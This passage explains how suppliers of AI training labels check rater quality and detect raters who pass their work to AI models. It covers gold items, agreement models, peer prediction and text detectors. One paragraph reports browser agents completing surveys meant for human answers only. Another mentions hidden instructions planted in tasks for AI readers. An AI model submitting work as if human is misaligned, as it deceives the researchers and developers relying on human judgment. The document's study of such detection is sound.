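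Gold questions fail if raters can recognise them, even when the answer key is perfect. Checco, Bates and Demartini pointed out in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that cooperating workers can do this because the set of gold questions is small and its items recur. In a job with 2,000 tasks, three workers per task and 100 gold questions, each gold question would appear about 14 times under Figure Eight's default settings, even if each worker did nine pages after the quiz, while each ordinary task would appear three times. In the paper's model of such a job, workers who pooled what they had seen would almost certainly recognise a given gold question once 50 of them had taken part.

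The researchers then simulated this with records from two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. One job had 336 workers and an unusually large share of gold questions, 12.4%, which the researchers also reduced to see the effect. The other had 230 workers and 4.3% gold questions. The researchers assumed that every worker cooperated, answered the suspected gold questions properly and guessed the rest. Average accuracy on gold questions never fell below the 70% limit, so a supplier that checked only gold scores would have accepted a great many guesses. Workers saved about half their time in the larger job. In the smaller one, they could finish in a fifth of the usual time when gold questions were scarce or few workers judged each ordinary question.

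The assumption that everybody cooperates is strong. The researchers estimate that workers would save almost no time if only a tenth of them took part.

They also ran an experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, who read product reviews and decided whether each one mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw no warnings, a second saw a warning on every gold question, and a third saw unreliable warnings. Workers with reliable warnings spent more time on the gold questions but didn't neglect the others. Their average accuracy was 87%, compared with 79% in the group without warnings, and they took about as long overall. Unreliable warnings made no measurable difference.

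This result is more encouraging than the simulation's, and the researchers suggest that the workers may have been less stressed. But the workers knew they were in an experiment, and the researchers had given them the tool. People who look for a way to spot gold items themselves may well use it differently.

### Defences

A larger gold set makes its questions harder to recognize, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used gold question next is cheaper, but it made no significant difference in their simulations. Looking for workers who spend less time on ordinary questions can catch cheats, but it also catches honest people who work quickly or who take extra care when they notice a test.

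They consider it ideal to generate new items that differ enough from one another, but this takes careful design. Keeping raters longer also helps, because the supplier then gives fewer entrance quizzes and exposes each item less often.

For specialist work, a supplier could make gold items from ordinary tasks. Several experts would independently judge some real tasks, and those on which they agree would serve as gold for a week or two before being retired. Raters couldn't recognize these items by their style, but the items could still stand out if they went to more people than ordinary tasks do. Preventing that in a job of 20,000 tasks, with three ratings each and 5% gold, would take more than 1,000 gold items, or over 500 hours of work at half an hour of expert time per item. Most suppliers will probably accept some reuse and save fresh items for sensitive projects.

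Fresh gold items are less effective against a saboteur. Someone who is normally right 90% of the time but deliberately answers a random 5% of tasks falsely would still pass the ten-item test about 85% of the time. A saboteur who is honest about everything except one company's medicines will pass any number of gold items on other subjects.

Random audits are a better defence because they can include the labels the saboteur wants to falsify. But suppose the saboteur has submitted 1,000 labels, 20 of them deliberately false, and a reviewer checks 50. The reviewer should expect to find about one deliberately false label alongside roughly five honest mistakes, with no way to tell which it is. The supplier would have to collect errors over time and check whether they concentrate on one subject or always favour the same side.

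Suppliers get more from an expert's time if they use it to check data that look odd. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, tested a system that sets workers' pay and learns when to consult a trusted expert. They found that consulting the expert could limit the damage from workers who coordinate their answers, even when each consultation was expensive. They used real datasets but simulated workers, so it is still unclear how well the system would handle people who adapt to it.

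Raters can pass gold items, like entrance exams, by giving them to an AI model. In Zhai and colleagues' tests in early 2026, the best model got 48% of the corrected exam's text questions right, and newer models are stronger. Most gold items are far easier than those questions, so a rater who submits a model's answers may outscore an honest specialist.

A supplier might respond by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. For many of those items, the model would be right and the answer key wrong, which was also a problem for Humanity's Last Exam. Every item that a model fails therefore needs another expert check before anyone uses it to judge a rater.

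## Estimating expertise from agreement between raters

A supplier without an answer key can learn something about its raters' expertise by giving the same items to several of them and measuring how often they agree. Raters who work independently would choose the same answer mainly because they know it is right, so raters who know more should agree with one another more often. This takes less expert time than writing gold items, but some items must go to more than one person. On a job of 20,000 items, sending a random 10% to three people instead of one adds 4,000 labels, which raises the cost of labelling by 20%.

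### Accuracy without an answer key

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

*Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) solves this equation for p, using the rate at which the two raters agree. If they agree on 68% of items, p must be 80%. The supplier can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers.

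The calculation assumes the two raters are equally good, but a third rater makes this assumption unnecessary. Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce these figures.

On yes-or-no questions, three raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree with one another as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, if their errors are independent, because people who are usually wrong also tend to give the same answers. A supplier of raters therefore has to assume that most of them do better than chance. That is reasonable for people who have passed an entrance exam, except on questions where most of them share the same mistake.

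### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often people made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. Their model gives each rater a table of how likely they are to give each response for each possible true answer. It assumes that, for any given true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

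The supplier knows neither the tables nor the answers, but it could estimate either one from the other. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation, or EM, therefore starts with a rough guess at the answers, uses it to estimate the tables, uses the tables to improve the answers, and repeats. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". The data supplier Toloka includes the method in its software library.

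Suppose three raters judge whether the doses in six AI answers are safe. The algorithm can start by treating each answer's share of "unsafe" votes as the probability that it is unsafe.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Carl | Chance that it is unsafe, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 87% |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | safe | 33% | 23% |
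| 4, 5 and 6 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 0% |

The starting probabilities add up to 1.67 unsafe answers and 4.33 safe ones. Ben called the first two answers unsafe, and together these count as 1.33 unsafe answers and 0.67 safe ones. The algorithm therefore estimates that he recognises an unsafe answer 80% of the time (1.33 / 1.67) and wrongly calls a safe answer unsafe 15% of the time (0.67 / 4.33). The same calculation gives the other two tables.

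| Rater | Says "unsafe" when the answer is unsafe | Says "unsafe" when the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 31% |
| Ben | 80% | 15% |
| Carl | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm then re-estimates whether each answer is safe. About 28% of answers are unsafe by its current estimate (1.67 / 6). For the first answer, it multiplies this share by the probability that each rater would respond as they did to an unsafe answer: 0.28 × 1.00 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.22. The same product for a safe answer is 0.72 × 0.31 × 0.15 × 1.00 = 0.03. The first figure is 87% of the total before rounding, so the estimated probability that the dose is unsafe is now 87%, much higher than before. Carl's vote for "safe" made no difference, because he would have said "safe" either way.

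After more rounds, the probability for the first two answers approaches 100%, and for the third it settles at about 18%. The 18% means very little, because only Ana and Ben provide any information, and the six answers fit equally well whether Ana or Ben was right about the third. A different starting guess would have led to a different figure. A supplier therefore needs at least three informative raters and far more than six items before relying on these estimates.

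With reliable tables, the method can overrule a majority. If a rater who is right 95% of the time disagrees with two who are each right 60% of the time, the odds are about 8 to 1 that the first rater is right, even though a simple vote would favor the other two.

### Choosing how much to estimate

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews several versions of the model. On a five-point scale, a full table has 20 independent probabilities for each rater, so a pool of 1,000 raters has 20,000, and many raters won't have rated enough items in common with others to estimate theirs. A simpler version, which gives each rater a single accuracy, needs less data but would overrate someone like Carl, who is right about 72% of the time only because most of the correct answers are "safe".

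Other versions also estimate how hard each item is. This matters if a supplier sends its hardest tasks to its best specialists, because they will disagree more often than beginners doing easy work and could look less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that EM may stop at a solution that small changes can't improve, even when a very different one would fit the data better. One precaution is to run EM from several starting points and check whether the same raters get low accuracy estimates each time.

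### How a spammer appears

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as someone whose ratings don't depend on the truth. In such a person's table, the probability of saying "unsafe" is the same whether or not the answer is unsafe. Carl fits this definition, and so would someone who said "unsafe" at random half the time. The definition also includes a person who tried hard but misunderstood the instructions completely, because it doesn't depend on motive.

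For questions with two answers, Raykar and Yu calculate

spammer score = (α + β − 1)²

where α is how often the rater recognises an unsafe answer and β is how often they recognise a safe one. Carl's score is (0 + 1 − 1)² = 0. Ana's is 0.48 and Ben's is 0.42, and a perfect rater would score 1. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't rise when one answer happens to be more common.

A rater who gets every item wrong also scores 1. This makes sense for aggregation, because someone who read the scale upside down provides as much information as a perfect rater once the algorithm reverses their labels. But it would be a mistake to decide whom to pay from the score alone. Reversal also works poorly for someone who is honest about most subjects and lies about one, because the algorithm uses a single table to describe all of their work.

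### Crowd-BT and preference labels

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a term for the rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a quality η, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference between two items. If P is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A is better than B, then

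P(rater prefers A) = ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

When P is 0.73, a perfect rater (η = 1) chooses A with probability 0.73, and a rater with η = 0.9 chooses it with probability 0.68. A spammer (η = 0.5) chooses A with probability 0.5 whatever the scores are, so the spammer's labels can't change the scores. A rater with η = 0 chooses A with probability 0.27, and the model treats each of their votes as a vote for the other answer.

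Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, Crowd-BT alternates between two estimates, here the scores and the raters' qualities. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with every η at 1 if the raters are better than spammers on average, and otherwise setting each rater's starting η from their results on a few gold items. In tests on real data, estimating the raters' qualities improved the rankings. A version that also chose the next pair to compare and the rater to compare it reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labelling cost.

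*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still used Crowd-BT as one of its comparison methods. Oddly, in Crowd-BT a rater with η at 0.9 picks the worse answer about 10% of the time even when the difference is obvious. The same paper tests models in which the rater's precision multiplies the difference in scores, so imprecise raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. These models seem to describe a tired expert better. Chen and colleagues object that an earlier model of this general kind cannot distinguish a spammer from someone who reverses their answers.

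Crowd-BT ranks a fixed set of items that people compare many times, whereas a feedback project may collect only one label on each pair of answers. A developer could address this by estimating η while training the reward model, which can score answers that few people have compared. The developer would then be judging raters partly by how well they agreed with an unfinished reward model, so early mistakes could affect both the model and the estimates of η.

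### Rewarding informative agreement

These models estimate quality after the work is done. Peer prediction gives raters a reason to do the work properly by paying them according to how informative their answers are about other raters' answers. The simplest rule pays two raters whenever they agree, but both could then earn the maximum by always answering "A".

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fixed this for questions with two answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with more answers and called it correlated agreement. For two answers, it works like this:

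1. Choose an item that both raters have judged, and give 1 point if their answers match.
2. Choose one other item from the first rater's work and a different one from the second rater's work, and subtract 1 point if those answers match.
3. Repeat this for many items and take the average.

If two raters always say "A", their answers to the same item always match, but so do their answers to different items, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. If two independent raters are each 80% accurate, and A and B are correct equally often, their answers match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so each has an expected score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. A rater who guesses scores 0 on average, whoever the other rater is.

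A score also depends on the other rater's ability. A rater who is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.06 when compared with raters who are right 60% of the time, and so does a 60% rater compared with 80% raters. A supplier should therefore compare people's scores only if their peers were similarly accurate. The supplier also needs many shared items, because a guesser has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 0.18 on 25 items but less than a 1% chance on 100.

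With more than two possible answers, correlated agreement can count two different answers as a match if raters give them to the same item more often than chance would predict. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 may count. Shnayder and colleagues show why this is necessary in peer grading for online courses. If only identical grades counted, two graders who both reported 1 whenever they thought a 1 or a 2 was right would score higher than honest graders. In their data, which covered 325,523 grades on 104 grading questions, the condition that makes it safe to count only identical grades held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

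Under the assumptions of Shnayder and colleagues, no strategy earns more on average than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the items earns less. One assumption is that raters can't tell which items they share. Another is that they care only about their average payment, so the guarantee doesn't cover a saboteur who would give up some pay to damage the model. It may also fail if the supplier dismisses everyone below a cut-off, because a rater near the cut-off then has more to consider than their average payment.

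The items must also be alike except for their answers, so that raters have nothing else to agree on. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work, that raters who coordinate on some other feature may do better than honest ones. For example, if every rater picks the longer answer, and it appears in position A half the time, they match on every shared item and on half of the different ones. They score 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest raters who are right 80% of the time. This can happen without collusion, since many people may just like long answers. Raters can also agree by using an AI model's answers, and *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts correlated agreement to account for this.

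One remedy is to include a few raters the supplier trusts. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater whose accuracy is better than chance, honest effort by everyone becomes essentially the only stable outcome under their rule. The supplier doesn't have to reveal who the trusted raters are.

### When most raters are wrong

Dawid and Skene's model can favor a minority's judgment over the majority's only if it already estimates that the minority is more reliable. Suppose four family doctors and a pharmacologist judge 100 answers about drug interactions. The doctors all learned the same outdated rule, so they misjudge the same 30 answers and get the other 70 right. The pharmacologist gets all 100 right. Because the doctors always agree, the algorithm estimates that they are always right and that the pharmacologist is right 70% of the time.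 A supplier that dismissed its lowest-scoring rater would lose the only one who knew the current rule. More labels from doctors who learned the outdated rule would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

The independence assumption has failed here, although nobody cheated. Raters who deliberately coordinate break it too, and would need different methods to detect.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) offer a way to find knowledge that only a minority has. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

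One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual share of yes votes, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. The method works because people who know the right answer often know the common mistake as well.

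Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art results show that majority voting can go badly wrong when everyone relies on the same background knowledge. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that most art is cheap, so the vote counted that same fact many times.

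Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions, which were used in the one study with Mechanical Turk workers. In that study, people predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the items, so the method could rarely overrule the majority. This result is discouraging for suppliers because these workers were the most like a large pool of raters.

The method also needs more raters per item than most feedback projects can afford. With three raters, the share who choose an answer can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to compare with a predicted share. Each rater also has to predict how many people will choose an answer, and a dishonest rater can help a favourite answer by predicting a low number. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this, but Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the rule is only guaranteed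 to work with a very large number of raters on each item.

The method also can't help when nobody in the group has the necessary knowledge, or when the question is one of taste. If a joke is more popular than people expected, that shows they misjudged one another, not that the joke is funny. The supplier could sensibly collect raters' predictions of how others will vote on a small sample of factual items, then send the items with surprising votes to a senior expert to see which raters had been right against the majority.

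### Honest disagreement and unstable opinions

Ibrahim and colleagues note that subjective tasks may have no objective answer. On such tasks, agreement methods can give careful raters low scores because they hold a minority preference. Suppose every item compares a short answer with a long one, in random positions, and 70% of raters always prefer the short answer while 30% always prefer the long one. A rater in the minority makes the same choice as a random colleague 30% of the time when both rate the same item, and 50% of the time when they rate different items. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of −0.20, which is lower than the 0 a person would score by guessing.

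Crowd-BT would treat the minority even worse, because it would probably set their η close to 0 and count each of their votes for a long answer as a vote for the short one. This would be indefensible under Coyne's authority model, in which raters act as a representative public. If the developer only wants to know which style most users prefer, the result might be correct, but the developer would never learn that almost a third of them disagree.

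A supplier can avoid some of these mistakes by checking whether each rater scores equivalent items consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this in two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater saw the same greeting and the same friendly reply three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request worded differently. In 281 comparisons of prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

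Most of these people were probably not acting in bad faith. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and did well on unambiguous items. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of it. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored an identical exchange very differently on different occasions. They attributed 57% to the rater having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. Only 9% suggested confusion about the task.

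Removing inconsistent raters changed the results a lot. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They did not establish whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

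The flipped verdicts could mean that careless ratings had been hiding real harms, or that the filter had removed people who sincerely held a more relaxed view. The scale may also explain part of the difference. Someone who scores almost every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely give two scores 15 points apart, so harsh raters can look consistent without reading closely. A developer that filters raters this way should at least check whether the average judgment moves, and in which direction.

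Raters who don't read the items should be inconsistent even on easy ones, while conscientious raters should vary only on hard ones, where their opinions are unsettled. A supplier can usually tell the two apart by combining repeated items with easy items that have known answers. It can also let raters say they have no preference, which is more useful than forcing them to choose between, say, two greetings.

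Showing raters the same item more than once won't reveal which of them read the instructions differently, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative can be as consistent as one who always takes it to mean comforting.

### Screening raters against an AI model

If few raters have worked on the same items, a supplier may be tempted to compare them with an AI model, which can redo everyone's work cheaply. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Auto-Features*, using British car adverts. Students at Manchester Metropolitan University had matched phrases in the adverts, such as "Alarm", to entries in the manufacturer's list of features.

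The researchers first tested whether the model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, could serve as a reference. It agreed with the students at a kappa of 0.68, while the students agreed with each other at 0.64. Because the samples were different, the researchers concluded only that the model was as reliable as one more human annotator. They then had it redo all 5,440 records and compared its answers with those of 44 annotator identities.

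The researchers had decided in advance to flag an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other people. Two students had done the same task in only 108 cases, so most identities had little or no human comparison, and the rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two identities based only on the comparison with the model. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other was an annotator with 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. They reviewed all 30 records by hand and found that whoever used each identity had misread the task. In one case, "Alarm" had been matched to a power socket and a steering wheel. The researchers replaced the 30 records with the model's labels.

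Dropping the original rule after it flagged nobody is a weakness, but the removals look right, because whether an advert mentions a steering wheel is a matter of fact and people checked every record before removing anyone. Agreement between humans and the model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693. This isn't evidence of better data, because removing the records that disagreed most with the model would raise agreement even if the model had been wrong about them.

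Screening raters by their agreement with a model is circular when the developer wants human judgment. Suppose half of a project's raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. If the screening model always prefers the longer answer, and the supplier keeps only raters who agree with it at least 70% of the time, the supplier will remove the second half. The share of choices favoring the longer answer then rises from 60% to 80%. The developer would train its next model on what looked like a strong human preference, although much of it came from the screening model.

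Agreement with a model can be useful for deciding which work to review, provided that a person makes the decision and also compares the rater with other people. It would be a poor test of whether raters do the work themselves, because someone who copied every answer from the same model would get a nearly perfect score.

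## Detecting raters who hand the work to an AI model

In AI substitution, a rater gives tasks to an AI model and submits its answers as their own. A licensed cardiologist who does this for every task will pass the identity and credential checks, because her identity and credentials are real, and will probably pass the gold items too. The developer then pays a specialist's rate for answers it could have generated for a few cents. It may also train its next model on an existing model's preferences, including its mistakes, while believing that a doctor has checked them.

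### When AI help is acceptable

Some AI use does no harm because the rater still makes the judgment. For example, a Brazilian lawyer might decide for herself which of two contract summaries is better, then ask a model to correct the English in her explanation. If she instead asks the model which summary is better and then writes the explanation herself, the judgment comes from the model even though she wrote the text.

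In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked researchers when the people they pay for written answers may use AI. Of the 120 who answered this question, 14 said never. About half could accept it in some circumstances, most often for polishing grammar.

Whether a rater's use of AI is a problem depends on what the label is for. Under Coyne's evidence model, a doctor who uses AI to find a dosing guideline and then reads it may give a better label. But if three doctors all rely on the same AI model, their labels are closer to one opinion than three. Under the authority model, the developer wants the public's own views, so even a very good AI suggestion defeats the purpose. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers concrete examples of allowed and forbidden uses, and asking them to disclose what they used. A supplier that hasn't done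 this will find it hard to say who has cheated.

### How common it is

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers hand their work to an AI model. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It labelled 46% of them as AI-written at a cut-off of 50% probability, and 33% at a cut-off of 98%. At the stricter cut-off, it correctly passed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The sample was tiny, and ChatGPT could already summarise easily.

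For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero asked people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants, whether they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) adds that about 800 people took part and that fewer than 10% used AI very frequently. Because the 34% includes anyone who had ever used AI this way, the share of answers written with AI's help was presumably lower. Some participants may also have hidden their use, although the researchers promised that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for later studies.

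Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-generated responses. This is weak evidence of how many workers use AI, since a researcher who had seen one such response counts the same as one who had seen thousands. Researchers worried about the problem were probably also more likely to reply.

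The rate of suspected AI use seems to depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in summer 2025, accepting only people with approval rates above 98%. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for suspected AI use. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who said they had may have been clicking at random.

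None of these studies measured how often specialists on feedback projects hand their work to an AI model. Specialists might be more careful because they have better-paid work to lose, but people also like to hand over chores such as writing a long rubric.

### Signals and countermeasures

The 44 researchers who had seen AI responses relied mostly on impressions to identify them. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Fourteen noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Only five used automated detectors.

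Finishing quickly is a doubtful sign that a rater used AI. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, the suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early.

Copying and pasting was a more useful signal. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every open question. A single copy or paste was too common to be a useful sign, since 31% of participants had done one or the other. When participants were also asked whom they would like to have dinner with, scientists such as Alan Turing appeared in 16 of the 46 suspected AI responses but in only one of the others. These signals don't catch people who are careful to hide what they do.

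The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested this on 720 Prolific workers with the same summarising task. Asking directly, and showing the abstract as an image that workers couldn't copy, cut estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made almost no difference. Among summaries that appeared to be human, those by workers who were asked directly kept fewer of the important keywords, so the request may have lowered the quality of their work. When questioned afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whom the most reliable signs identified as AI users admitted it.

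Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked them on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% may have used AI anyway. Blocking also removes the evidence that paste records would have provided.

A browser agent, an AI system that operates web pages on its own, may not need to paste text. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026. On a survey that asked for human answers only, the agents from Anthropic and Google each refused all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed 7 of 30. The agents that completed surveys nearly always identified themselves as AI when asked. That is encouraging, but a supplier can't count on a dishonest rater choosing an agent that refuses or identifies itself as AI.

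Suppliers can also hide instructions in a task that an AI model will read and a person won't see. Screen readers used by blind raters may pick up the same text, so a supplier would need to check for this before accusing anyone. Screen recording makes it harder for raters to hand the work to a model, but it intrudes considerably on their privacy and doesn't show whether they are using a model on another device, such as a phone.

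### Why a text detector is weak evidence against a person

The best detectors are much better than they were in 2023, when GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West's test. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas in which Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Leading AI models can also detect AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that they almost never mistook human writing for AI in a set of 9,687 English documents, although errors were more common on newer text.

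Rating work often looks nothing like those documents, since a rater's reason for preferring an answer may be a sentence or two. GPTZero and a similar tool, Originality.ai, performed poorly on very short samples in the same study, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

Detectors are also bad at distinguishing permitted help from cheating. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts with light AI edits and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of AI rewrites escaped both detectors after being processed to sound human. A supplier relying on these tools could accuse the Brazilian lawyer who had her grammar corrected and miss somebody who disguised a wholly AI-written explanation.

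The false positive rate also depends on the threshold for calling a text AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero rarely gave a false "AI" verdict on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as well made the false positive rate about ten times higher.

Even a small error rate adds up when a rater submits hundreds of texts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, and each rater writes 500 explanations. If the errors are independent, an honest rater has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once, so about 3,900 of 10,000 honest raters would be flagged. If the errors instead concentrate on particular writing styles, fewer raters will be affected, but the detector will flag them repeatedly, and the supplier may take the repeated flags as proof that they used AI.

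Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, looked at each respondent's answers together. They took three surveys from before 2020 and had AI models respond to them as well. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen AI response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

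When the AI saw only the question, the best existing detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the survey. When it imitated a particular person throughout a survey, the best detector in each setting averaged 0.61. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.75 by checking for habits such as answering optional questions and writing answers of similar length. They didn't test the leading commercial detectors, which might have done better.

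At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of humans, their method caught 28% of the imitations. If 100 raters in a pool of 1,000 worked this way, the supplier would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 45 honest people. A flag justifies checking a rater's work, perhaps with half an hour of fresh tasks on a supervised call, but dismissing someone because of a flag alone would be unfair.

### Labels with no text to inspect

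A preference label may be a single click, which has no writing style to examine and leaves nothing in the paste records. The supplier can examine only the pattern of choices, and an AI model's choices can look ordinary. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human at a time with an AI model and checked whether agreement within the group changed. On film ratings, the model was statistically indistinguishable from a human. On political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the test couldn't establish this, though that doesn't prove the model was distinguishable.

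Several raters who use the same model are easier to find, because they agree with one another even where the model is wrong. Plain correlated agreement rewards that. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues change the method so that raters get credit only for agreement that an AI model's labels don't explain. With two possible answers, it works like this:

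1. The supplier has an AI model label the items that the raters judged.
2. It sorts the items into groups according to the model's label, so that all the items on which the model chose A are together.
3. Within each group, it calculates plain correlated agreement between each rater and several others, which is the rate of matches on the same item minus the rate on different items.
4. It averages the results, giving larger groups more weight.

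If Z is the supplier's AI label and k is one of its possible values, the score is

S = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(match on the same item | Z = k) − P(match on different items | Z = k)]

On longer scales, two different answers can count as a match, as in plain correlated agreement, but the test now applies within each group. Answers h and l from raters i and j match if

P(Xᵢ = h, Xⱼ = l | Z = k) > P(Xᵢ = h | Z = k) × P(Xⱼ = l | Z = k)

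Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two raters' answers.

Suppose A and B are correct equally often, the model is right 80% of the time, and honest raters are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Among items where the model chose A, an honest rater will choose A 74% of the time. Two honest raters will match on 82% of shared items and about 62% of the time when their answers to different items are compared, so their score is the difference, 0.20. Two raters who copied the model will have answered A every time, so they will match in every comparison of either kind and score 0.

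| Pair of raters | Plain correlated agreement | After allowing for the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.50 | 0 |

The plain method works as long as copying is rare, because most copiers are then paired with honest raters and score lower than honest raters do with one another. In this example, copiers outscore honest raters once they make up about 24% of the pool.

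### How well the method works

Zhang and colleagues tested it on real labels. They treated these labels as honest and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the raters copied an AI model, up to a fifth guessed, and up to a fifth mostly followed the majority. One dataset had 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts.

On those preference labels, when cheats copied GPT-4, the new method had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for plain correlated agreement and 0.68 for Dawid and Skene's model. AUC here is the chance that a random honest rater scores higher than a random cheat. The older methods were also less dependable, because in a tenth of the runs their AUC was 0.43 or less, which means they ranked cheats above honest raters more often than not. The equivalent figure for the new method was 0.77.

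The new method's advantage over plain correlated agreement shrank to only 0.01 to 0.02 on labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments. Simulated cheats are also easier to detect than people who adapt, and some of the raters assumed to be honest may have been cheating already.

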